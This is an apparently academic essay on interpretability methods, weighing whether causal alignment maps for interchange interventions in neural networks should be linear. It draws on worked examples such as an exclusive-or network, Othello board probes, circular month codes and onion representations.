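| Activation site | Changes of coordinates the weights can absorb | Does the symmetry count against single-neuron maps? |
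|---|---|---|
| Residual stream without normalisation | Any invertible linear map | Yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Orthogonal maps and uniform scaling | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same, after moving the mean subtraction into earlier weights | Yes |
| Value vectors inside an attention head | Any invertible linear map within the head | Yes |
| Hidden layer of an MLP with ReLU | Reordering and positive scaling of neurons | No |
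| State of a standard recurrent network | Reordering, and sometimes sign changes | No |

The hierarchical equality network has no residual stream, so this symmetry does not explain why rotations succeeded in its first layer.

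## Judging the argument from linear readout by later layers

The symmetry of the residual stream is a reason to allow linear maps, but not to exclude curved ones. Later layers might provide a reason to exclude curved maps, because each layer starts by multiplying the activation vector by a weight matrix. This suggests that the information they use lies along directions that a matrix can pick out.

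### What a matrix product picks out

An attention head multiplies the stream by three matrices. This gives it queries, which express what one position is looking for, keys, which the head compares with the queries, and values, which it copies from one position to another. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix before it applies a non-linear function. The unembedding matrix produces the token scores, which are also called logits. Leaving normalisation aside, a component that reads a single vector h has the form

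G(Wh),

where W is its reading matrix and G is everything it does afterwards.

Such a reader responds identically to any two activations with the same Wh. Suppose W has a single row, (3, 1), so the reader receives 3h₁ + h₂. It receives 5 from (1, 2), (0, 5) and (2, −1), because these vectors differ only by multiples of (1, −3), which W sends to zero. In general, h is the sum of a part in the row space of W (the set of all weighted sums of W's rows) and a part perpendicular to that space. W sends the perpendicular part to zero, so only the row-space part can affect the reader.

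If P is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of the reader's weight matrix, then h_base + P(h_source − h_base) gives the reader exactly what the source would have given it. An orthogonal map can therefore always transfer everything that one reader takes from the source. But this transfers all of the reader's variables together, and an interchange intervention usually has to change one variable while keeping the others fixed. Linear readout doesn't guarantee that a linear map can change one variable separately.

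Researchers usually rely on a looser version of the argument. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call features that lie along directions "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can select such a feature in a single step. They accept that a network can also build non-linear codes and read them over several layers, but their intuition is that doing so is generally inefficient.

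Geiger and colleagues give a similar reason for using rotations in DAS. They acknowledge that a rotation will give imperfect IIA if a variable lies on a curved surface in activation space, and that an invertible neural network may suit such a variable better. But they think these nonlinear maps are hard to find, and unlikely to be necessary given the linear connections within networks. They left testing this judgement to future work.

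### A concept that no linear probe can read

Let h = (x₁, x₂), where each entry is 0 or 1. Two ReLU units take h as input, and the network outputs their sum, |x₁ − x₂|. This is exclusive-or, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

| h | x₁ − x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
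| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. No linear probe can read exclusive-or from h. Suppose w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive exactly when the inputs differ. Then the sum of its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would be positive. But its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, which would have to be zero or negative.

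A linear alignment map still works perfectly. Rotating h by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to x₁ − x₂ and another proportional to x₁ + x₂, and we exchange only the first. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the difference becomes 1 and the sum stays at 2. The new activation is (1.5, 0.5) and the output is 1, as the algorithm predicts. The output after an exchange is always the absolute value of the source's difference, so all sixteen base-source pairs give the right answer. The value map is not linear, since it sends 0 to "same" and both 1 and −1 to "different".

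This test is easy to pass. The algorithm's only variable determines the output by itself, so exchanging the whole of h would also give 100% IIA. Adding a third unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which computes "and" as a second output, makes the test harder. Exchanging the whole vector now fails, because with the same base and source, "and" drops to 0 when it should keep its base value of 1. Exchanging only x₁ − x₂ still gets both outputs right for all sixteen pairs, because the third unit depends only on x₁ + x₂.

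Linear decodability and a linear causal role are therefore different properties. A concept is linearly decodable at h if a linear probe can read it there. Its causal role is confined to a linear subspace if exchanging that subspace has the effects the algorithm predicts for exchanging the concept. In this network, exclusive-or has a linear causal role but is not linearly decodable. Conversely, if h had a third coordinate that no later layer used, a linear probe could read it perfectly, but exchanging it would not affect the output. An analyst whose linear probe fails should therefore still try a linear alignment map.

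### Exclusive-or or only its ingredients

It is less clear whether h represents exclusive-or or just the two inputs. The difference x₁ − x₂ contains slightly more than exclusive-or, because its sign shows which input was 1. The ReLU units discard the sign. A second rotation, which Geiger and colleagues used to split a subspace in BERT, can't split this one because it has only one dimension.

A different reader can also compute exclusive-or from the same h. Let s = x₁ + x₂. Then ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2. In a network with this reader, exchanging x₁ − x₂ has no effect, so the analyst has to exchange x₁ + x₂ instead. The two networks have the same h, but a different direction stands for exclusive-or in each. The alignment therefore depends on both h and its readers. It is safest to say that h contains the two inputs and that later units compute exclusive-or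 from one direction.

Some accounts of representation would allow a stronger description. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues use three conditions: the internal state carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The direction x₁ − x₂ meets all three in the first network. It determines exclusive-or, the ReLU units use it, and an intervention could set it to 1 when the inputs are the same. On this account it represents exclusive-or, even though no linear probe can read the concept. The two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, so the choice between them mainly affects how a paper describes what its alignment has found.

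### The invariant-subspace theorem

Saurez and colleagues offer a proof that linear readout forces features into linear subspaces. They call a feature communicable if it appears in more than one context and a linear interface can recover it. The interfaces they consider are the unembedding matrix and the combined value and output matrices of an attention head. An interface recovers a feature if some weighted sum of its outputs depends only on the feature's value. The theorem states that the information about a communicable feature lies in the same subspace in every context. For example, the feature France should lie in the same subspace for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

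A weighted sum of the interface's outputs is also a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, w·h. If two contexts have the same feature value, w·h must be the same for both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The interface therefore reads the feature along w in every context.

The definition already contains most of the conclusion, because a feature counts as communicable only if it is linearly decodable. Exclusive-or does not meet the definition at h, although the network uses it. The theorem therefore applies to features that a linear readout recovers, but does not show that the variables of a network's algorithm must be among them. Saurez and colleagues say that features that work through non-linear gating, such as attention scores, may behave differently.

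In the modular division experiment, a network with an MLP output head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe reached about 20%. This is only weak evidence that linear connections cause linear representations. Random guessing among the 97 possible answers would score about 1%, so the activations did contain some linearly readable information. If a network with an ordinary unembedding reaches 95% accuracy, some linear probe must reach 95% too, because the unembedding is itself a linear classifier. The MLP head also begins with a matrix product, so it has the form G(Wh), like the two ReLU units. Yet the linear probe usually failed to decode the answer from the head's input, so a linear first step is not enough to make a concept linearly decodable.

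Saurez and colleagues also derived the prediction that the name of a class should point in the direction of the matching feature. They tested this in Llama 3 8B by comparing the activations for class names with those for sentences that express a class without naming it. On four datasets, 86% to 98% of attention heads placed the name closer to sentences from its own class than to sentences from other classes. Using the names as directions, with no training, the best head correctly classified about 84% of examples for six classes of animals and 52% for six emotions. These accuracies somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best of many heads. The results are good evidence that some features have stable directions, but they don't show that the architecture requires this.

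### Where only a weighted sum remains

The readout argument does apply just before the output. In a language model, the difference between two tokens' logits determines which is more likely, and that difference is a weighted sum of the entries in the last activation vector. Whatever decides between the tokens must therefore be linearly readable from that vector.

But this doesn't extend to earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that theories that derive linear structure from the unembedding apply only to the last layer. For sentiment, however, linear probes and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour) both work best in the middle layers. Something other than the unembedding has to explain the linear structure there.

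The last hidden layer of the hierarchical equality network shows what a linear readout implies for alignment maps. The network turns its third-layer activations into scores for "true" and "false" with one matrix product. An interchange intervention with a linear map replaces h_base with h_base + B(h_source − h_base), where B is a fixed matrix. The difference between the two scores then has the form

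a(base) + c(source),

where the first term depends only on the base and the second only on the source.

Suppose we exchange the variable for the left pair. The answer should be "true" if the source's left pair and the base's right pair both match or both don't, and "false" otherwise. The sum would have to be positive in the two "true" cases and negative in the two "false" ones. But the sums for the two "true" cases have the same total as those for the two "false" cases, just as they did for the linear probe, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. If the four cases are equally common, no linear map can score above 75%, whether it is orthogonal or oblique and however the network learned the task.

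This helps explain why Geiger and colleagues found IIA close to chance in the third layer. It also shows how Sutter and colleagues got almost perfect scores there with RevNets. After the exchange, the network had only a weighted sum left to compute, which cannot compare a variable from the source with a variable from the base. So the inverse of φ must have made the comparison and produced an activation that led to the right answer. The linear result is more informative in this case because the network has finished comparing the two pairs by the third layer.

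### Readers in the middle of a network

Earlier in a network, the row-space argument often excludes no directions. If W has as many independent rows as h has coordinates, it sends only the zero vector to zero, so its row space is the whole activation space. An unembedding matrix may have about 50,000 rows for 4,000 coordinates, and the input matrix of an MLP layer usually has more rows than columns. A single attention head reads from a smaller subspace. In BERT-base, each head's queries have 64 coordinates and the residual stream has 768, but the twelve heads of one layer can together cover all 768.

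Once W passes on all of h, the rest of the reader can compute nonlinear functions of it. An MLP layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function of h over a bounded region. For example, it could respond to the angle of a two-dimensional vector but not its length, although no linear map can exchange the angle alone. Linear connections therefore allow such a code and at most increase the computation needed to read it. Lee and colleagues consider the explanation based on ease of retrieval largely speculative.

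Linear decodability also doesn't guarantee that the next layer can easily use a feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that a plane can separate a feature's positive and negative cases by an arbitrarily small margin. With two such features, there may be no MLP layer that makes their "and" and "or" readable by a linear probe. The paper therefore adopts a stricter definition that limits the readout error.

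Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the way a network stores features from the way it reads them. In their model, the activation vector is a weighted sum of m feature directions, with at most k features active at a time. They compare how many dimensions d are enough to recover every feature:

- With a non-linear decoder, d only needs to grow in proportion to k log(m/k).
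- With a linear decoder, d must grow at least in proportion to (k²/log k) log(m/k), and growth in proportion to k² log m is enough.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of active features doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and quadruples those needed for linear decoding. Adding a bias and an activation function to each linear readout makes little difference. A network can therefore store features as directions that its individual neurons cannot read accurately, so evidence for linear storage is not necessarily evidence for linear readout.

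Attention scores don't have the form G(Wh) for a single vector h, because they depend on two positions. The score between positions i and j is

(Khᵢ)·(Qhⱼ),

where K and Q are the key and query matrices. This is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed, but it is a product when both vary. Suppose each vector holds a single number, 1 or −1, and both matrices equal 1. The score is 1 when the numbers are the same and −1 when they differ. The head has compared them in one step, although neither vector contains the result and no linear probe could read it from the two vectors side by side. When a position attends to itself, the score is a quadratic function of h.

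Normalisation makes even the exact row-space statement false. After RMSNorm, a reader receives Wh/‖h‖, up to a constant. If W = (1, 0), it receives 1 from (3, 0) but 0.6 from (3, 4), even though these vectors differ only in a direction that W sends to zero. Saurez and colleagues prove that LayerNorm maps a feature's direction to another fixed direction, unless all coordinates of the original direction are equal. The feature's strength after normalisation still depends on the whole vector.

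The stream also carries h past the next layer, and each later layer reads it together with what other layers have added. In the exclusive-or example, a first layer could write |x₁ − x₂| into an empty third coordinate, and a second layer could then read it with a single weight. Exclusive-or would be linearly decodable only after the first layer. When many layers remain, the output can depend on h in a very non-linear way, even though each layer begins with a matrix product.

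### Matching the map to the reader

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose a standard that accounts for these differences between readers. They argue that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activations, since this shows how much information the component could extract. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Some wanted linear probes, on the grounds that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. Others wanted the probe that extracts the most information, or the simplest probe that performs well.

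| Component | What it computes from the stream | Probe that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Weighted sums, then probabilities | Linear |
| Attention scores | Products of two linear readouts | A head with its own query and key matrices |
| MLP layer | Weighted sums, a non-linear function, and more weighted sums | An MLP of the same size |

They applied the principle to syntax trees, which record which word in a sentence depends on which other word. They froze a language model and trained new query and key matrices so that the attention weights predicted the tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries about 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained model. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for queries and keys as in earlier work, recovered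 at most 23 bits. A probe that is more restricted than the model component reading a representation can therefore underestimate the information available to that component.

The principle sets an upper limit on what a component uses. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's attention heads, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads may use the syntactic information jointly, or they may not use most of it.

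If we applied the same standard to alignment maps, the permitted class of maps would depend on the activation site. Only linear maps would be allowed just before the unembedding, while a site that feeds an MLP layer could justify a non-linear map about as complex as that layer. The standard becomes less useful as more layers follow the site, because a powerful enough readout can extract everything the activations contain. A map as flexible as ten transformer layers would probably bring back the problems of unrestricted maps. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, say that researchers never settled the debate about probes and that the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity now affects alignment maps.

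An alignment map also serves a different purpose from a probe. A probe stands in for the network's later layers, so it should be able to compute what they can. In an interchange intervention, the later layers themselves read the activations, after the inverse of φ has restored them to their ordinary form. In the exclusive-or network, φ only has to isolate x₁ − x₂, and the ReLU units then compute |x₁ − x₂|. The value map is closer to a probe because it assigns meanings to the exchanged coordinates, and the principle of matching the later layers' abilities seems easier to apply to it. The rule |x₁ − x₂| is a reasonable value map because two ReLU units compute it, whereas a look-up table that no later layer could compute would be suspect.

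The ability of later layers to compute non-linear functions is therefore not enough to justify a non-linear φ. The analyst also needs evidence that later layers use the variable separately from the others and that no linear map can separate them. A vector that stores one variable in its angle and another in its length would meet these conditions if one later layer responded only to the angle and another only to the length.

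## Checking whether the concept is linearly represented

A network with linear connections can still encode a concept nonlinearly in its middle layers, so a researcher who wants to rely on a linear map needs evidence about how networks store that concept. Most papers cite the linear representation hypothesis for this, but the name covers several claims, and not all of them are relevant to alignment maps.

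### Several claims under one name

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses in which a concept such as gender can be linear:

- **Subspace:** the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", and so on for every such pair.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
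- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues prove that these senses are connected in the last layer. Let h be the last activation vector, and let u_queen and u_king be the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two words. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h·(u_queen − u_king). If the difference for every such male-female pair is a positive multiple of one vector g, then the log-odds for each pair are a positive multiple of h·g, so g works as a linear probe for gender. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds by the same multiple of v·g. To raise them without changing other concepts, v·g must be positive and v must be perpendicular to the other concepts' vectors. The vectors g and v can differ, although Park and colleagues define an inner product under which they coincide.

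An interchange intervention has to work for every pair of inputs, but the variable may occupy several dimensions and doesn't need a fixed steering vector. It also doesn't need to be readable by a linear probe, as the exclusive-or network shows.

*Toy Models of Superposition* combined two claims in its definition of linear representation, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Chris Olah, a co-author, revised the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and now considers only the linear behaviour essential. This means that the vectors of two features add when both are present, and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. A feature may therefore have several dimensions. For example, if its values form a circle around the origin, moving outwards makes the feature stronger and moving around the circle changes its meaning.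 Olah says he is not confident that this definition will last.

The claims also differ in how many concepts they cover. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many features linearly from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features does not show that the rest are linear. A network may also encode knowledge without storing it as a feature. For example, a collection of circuits could together move a chess knight correctly even if none of them contains the rule for how knights move.

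Lee and colleagues add that the weak version is very hard to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts claimed to be linear. It is also little help in choosing a map, because the concept under study may or may not be one of the linear ones.

### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on next-token prediction. In their model of language, every token has a yes-or-no value for each of a set of concepts. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

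Suppose that the model gives the same odds of female against male in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. If f is the vector for one of these contexts, then

f·(u_queen − u_king) = f·(u_woman − u_man).

This holds for every such f, so the two differences are the same except in directions that none of these contexts uses. Apart from those directions, gender has a single direction. The assumption about the odds is true when all concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues accept that it is too strict for real language.

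Their other theorem therefore concerns contexts that determine the concept. If a context rules out male words, their probability should be zero, and the model can only approach zero by making the log-odds larger and larger. With the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent turns every pair's difference towards the same direction, the one that separates "female" contexts from "male" contexts by the widest margin. The proof uses a simplified loss that covers only part of the training problem.

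Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning conditional probabilities and does not depend on a particular architecture. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a theorem that supports a similar conclusion. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same next-token probabilities or in none of them.

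These arguments apply to the last layer and are strongest for yes-or-no concepts that distinguish one possible next word from another. They give little reason to expect a direction for a result that the model computes halfway through and never outputs.

Whether a model represents a fact linearly may also depend on how often the fact appears in the training data. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who tried to predict the vector for an object, such as a capital city, by applying one matrix and one constant vector to the activations for its country. This worked for relations whose words often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital. It failed for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds well.

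### What interventions have shown

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between matching words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. They also tested whether these directions control the output. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector at increasing strength moved "queen" to first place and pushed "king" out of the top five. This is good causal evidence, but it all comes from the last layer, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers.

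In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions of family trees, room layouts, metro maps and similar structures. They trained a linear map into a smaller space where the distance between two entities should show whether they are related and the direction between them should show how. In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with the true structure peaked in the middle layers, at about 0.80 for whether a relation exists and 0.50 to 0.70 for its type. The correlation was near zero with random weights, so the map was not creating the structure by itself. Adding a relation's direction to an entity's activations also shifted the model's answers.

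The map in this study is linear, but distance is not a linear function of the activations, so the reading step resembles a non-linear value map. The code also has limits, since adding two entities to a description cut the scores for relation type by more than half in some domains.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), is the broadest comparison that uses interchange interventions. One of its tasks uses multiple-choice questions, and the variable is the position of the right answer. If the right answer is the fourth option in the source, the exchange should make the model give the letter of the base's fourth option. Another task tests whether a method can change the continent or country that a model associates with a city without changing the city's other attributes. A third tests whether a method can find the carried digit in two-digit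 addition.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that pick from ready-made coordinates: single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and the features of a sparse autoencoder. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table shows IIA in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Carried digit |
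|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Chosen neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Chosen principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Chosen autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest score in every column, which suggests that directions represent these variables better than neurons do. Part of its lead is expected because DAS fits its directions to the variable, while the other methods can only choose among existing coordinates. No method in the comparison learns a nonlinear map, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether one would do better.

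Some scores are also modest. For country in the city task, DAS reaches only 64% in its best layer. A method that exchanges nothing would score about 50%, because half of the exchanges should change the answer and half should not. A linear subspace controls country to some extent, but these results are far from showing that country sits in a subspace of its own.

### An Othello board that looked non-linear

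A low score for a linear map does not always mean that the network uses a non-linear code. The best-known case is a GPT model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Li and colleagues (2023) concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were right 99% of the time at the fourth layer.

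The model predicts moves for both players, so it can represent each position from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to that player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Working out a disc's colour therefore requires comparing whose disc it is with whose turn it is. No linear probe could read this kind of comparison in the exclusive-or network, even when both facts had their own directions.

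An interchange intervention on colour would fail for some pairs of inputs, depending on which player is to move in each. Suppose black is to move in the base and white is to move in the source, and the analyst copies the subspace that encodes whether a particular disc belongs to the player to move. If the disc belongs to that player in the source, it is white there. After the exchange, it belongs to the player to move in the base, so it is black. An algorithm with a colour variable predicts white. When the same player is to move in both inputs, the exchange gives the right colour. An analyst who sees failures concentrated in one kind of pair should therefore try to redefine the variable. With a sufficiently flexible map, the analyst could miss the mistake, because the map would compute the colour itself and the failures would disappear.

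### A carried digit that rotations could not find

The carried digit in the benchmark may be a similar case. Adding 17 and 25 means carrying a 1 from the ones column. If the network has a variable for the carried digit, copying its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS got at most 65% of such exchanges right in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B it got 35%, which was at chance, while methods that choose neurons, principal components or autoencoder features got 43% to 44%. Mueller and colleagues think Llama did better because a two-digit number is one token in Llama, while each digit is a separate token in Gemma. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly.

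Later work on the same Llama model makes the first explanation more likely. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model represents a sum n as a point on each of several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, the point for n is at the angle 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a point. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit of the sum, and the longer periods help to identify the rest. A network that adds this way could find the sum without recording whether the last digits produced a carry.

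The same study used DAS to exchange the sum, and IIA reached about 100% after layer 18. So rotations work for the sum but mostly fail for the carried digit in the same model. This does not prove that the carried digit is absent, but it suggests changing the algorithm before changing the class of maps. A higher score for the carried digit would not prove that it is present either, because even linear maps can give false positives.

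### Circles and helices

Some concepts have a curved arrangement in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such arrangements by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder and examining what each group alone could reconstruct. They found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. Moving an activation along the circle predictably changed the model's answers to questions about dates.

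A single direction is not enough for a circle. Place the months 30 degrees apart, with January at 30 degrees, and take January as the base and July as the source:

| | Angle | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (base) | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| July (source) | 210° | −0.87 | −0.50 |
| After exchanging h₁ only | 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 |

The exchange produces the point for May. Exchanging both coordinates produces the point for July, and this works for every pair of months. A linear classifier can also identify the month from h. It scores each month by taking the dot product of h with that month's point, and the correct month always gets the highest score.

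Researchers disagree about whether to call a circular representation linear. The paper's first title was *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), and its later title adds "One-Dimensionally" before "Linear". Lee and colleagues still list circles as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the circle as a two-dimensional linear feature, because an invertible linear map always turns a two-dimensional subspace into another one. Olah's definition also allows this. The disagreement makes little difference to the choice of alignment map, because a rotation can exchange the whole circle as long as k is at least 2.

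The same is true of a helix, which is a circle stretched along a third direction and fits in three dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers as helices in two-digit addition. A number represented on several circles needs more dimensions. The six periods in *Arithmetic in the Wild* require up to twelve dimensions, and the subspace that worked best for addition had sixteen.

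Evidence for a linear map has to show that exchanging the values in the subspace changes the concept without changing the network's other variables. Showing that the concept fits in some linear subspace is not enough, because any twelve points fit in a subspace of at most twelve dimensions, however irregularly they lie.

Finding a circle also does not show that the network computes with it. Several groups, including Karkada and colleagues (2026), have found circular arrangements for cyclic concepts, and a model might plausibly answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving halfway around the circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. The circle was present at the token for the input month, but at the last token, where the model combines the month with the number, it did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. DAS could exchange the answer from layer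 18, so the answer was available several layers before the circle reliably appeared there.

At layer 18 the model seems to hold an ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, which later layers turn into February. Copying the relevant subspace from a question about months into an addition problem usually made the model output this sum, sometimes with an extra 100. The output differed depending on whether the sum for March was 3 or 15. On questions the model got wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the tests, such as 30 for twenty months after October. An analyst who saw the circle and chose "answer month" as the variable at layer 18 would have had an adequate linear map but the wrong value map, because "answer month" does not distinguish 3 from 15.

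### A code that no linear map can separate

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a stronger counterexample in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. They call it an onion representation. As Geiger and colleagues explain it, the network adds up one vector per position. Each vector's direction gives the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the position.

A simplified version shows why linear maps fail. Each sequence has two symbols, each A or B. An A adds to the first coordinate of h, and a B adds to the second coordinate. The symbol in position 1 adds 1, and the symbol in position 2 adds 0.1.

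| Sequence | h | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

Changing the second symbol from B to A moves h by (0.1, −0.1), and changing the first symbol from B to A moves it by (1, −1). A linear exchange multiplies the difference between source and base by a fixed matrix. To copy only the second symbol, this matrix would have to leave (0.1, −0.1) unchanged and turn (1, −1) into zero. No matrix can do both, because (1, −1) is ten times (0.1, −0.1), so no linear map works, orthogonal or oblique, for any value of k.

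An invertible curved map can separate the two symbols. One coordinate is the sign of h₁ − h₂, which gives the first symbol. The other is what remains after subtracting that sign (1 or −1), which is 0.1 if the second symbol is A and −0.1 if it is B. The code also violates Olah's scaling condition, because multiplying a symbol's vector by ten changes its position in the sequence, not its intensity.

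Language models may have less need for such a code, because a transformer has a separate residual stream for each token, while a recurrent network has to keep the whole sequence in one state. But a transformer often has to represent several facts at one token, so this difference doesn't rule the code out. Mueller and colleagues mention onion representations as one way a model might store the carried digit.

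### Whether language models have a non-linear variable

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues contains no clear counterexample. The onion representation comes from small networks trained on a single task. Months and numbers are arranged in curves, but a rotation can exchange a whole circle or helix. The survey also lists a code for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large, based on distances to central points, but reports no interchange intervention on it. That code is in the last layer, where the choice between two tokens depends on a weighted sum in any case.

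The statement therefore seems to hold, but it is weak evidence that language models have no such variables, because few researchers have looked for them. Lee and colleagues list nearly forty papers that use the hypothesis to justify linear methods and only six that report counterexamples. If researchers try only linear maps, a non-linear variable will get a low score or appear to be missing, as may have happened with the carried digit.

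### Checks for a particular concept

Lee and colleagues recommend stating the hypothesis for one feature, in one model, at one layer and on one dataset. Results can change with any of these. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of word analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Two studies of "gender" may also examine different things, such as noun pairs like "king" and "queen" in one and biased assumptions about nurses in the other. A study of six concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, found that linear probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. A published direction is therefore most useful as evidence when it comes from the same model, a nearby layer and inputs similar to those in the planned analysis.

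Whatever a linear probe shows, the analyst should then run an interchange intervention to test whether the network uses the concept. Lee and colleagues' definition of use applies only to features that a linear probe can read. That definition is too strict for alignment maps because it would exclude the exclusive-or network.

If rotations give a low IIA, the easiest next step is to increase k, in case the concept lies on a circle or helix. The analyst can also sort the failures by type of input pair. Failures that depend on another fact, such as whose turn it is in Othello, suggest that the network uses a related variable, which can be tested with the same linear method. If rotations give a high IIA for the inputs and result of a computation but a low IIA for a proposed step between them, the network may not take that step.

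A non-linear map is reasonable when these checks fail and the analyst can name a specific encoding, such as one that stores position in a vector's magnitude. The map should be only as flexible as that encoding requires. It should work on new inputs and fail on an untrained copy of the network.

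## Weighing simplicity as a reason for linear maps

An analyst must often choose between a linear map and a non-linear one with a higher IIA, without evidence about how the network encodes the concept. Occam's razor seems to favour the linear map. People who make this argument may mean that a simpler map is more likely to keep working on new inputs, or that a complex map may itself do the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

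### Simpler maps and new inputs

The claim about new inputs has a mathematical basis. Suppose the analyst chooses a class of at most 2ᵇ maps before seeing any data, so that b bits are enough to name any map in it. If a map fails on more than 5% of all interventions, its chance of getting 1,000 random interventions right is below 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁴. The chance that at least one such map in the class gets all 1,000 right is therefore below 2ᵇ⁻⁷⁴. For b = 50 this is about one in 17 million, so a map that gets all 1,000 right is almost certainly right on at least 95% of interventions of the same kind. For b = 100 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

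This calculation depends only on the number of maps in the class. It applies equally to a class of 2⁵⁰ strange non-linear maps, so it favours linear maps only where they form the smaller class. The analyst can also test generalisation directly, as Sutter and colleagues did with unseen names, instead of inferring it from simplicity.

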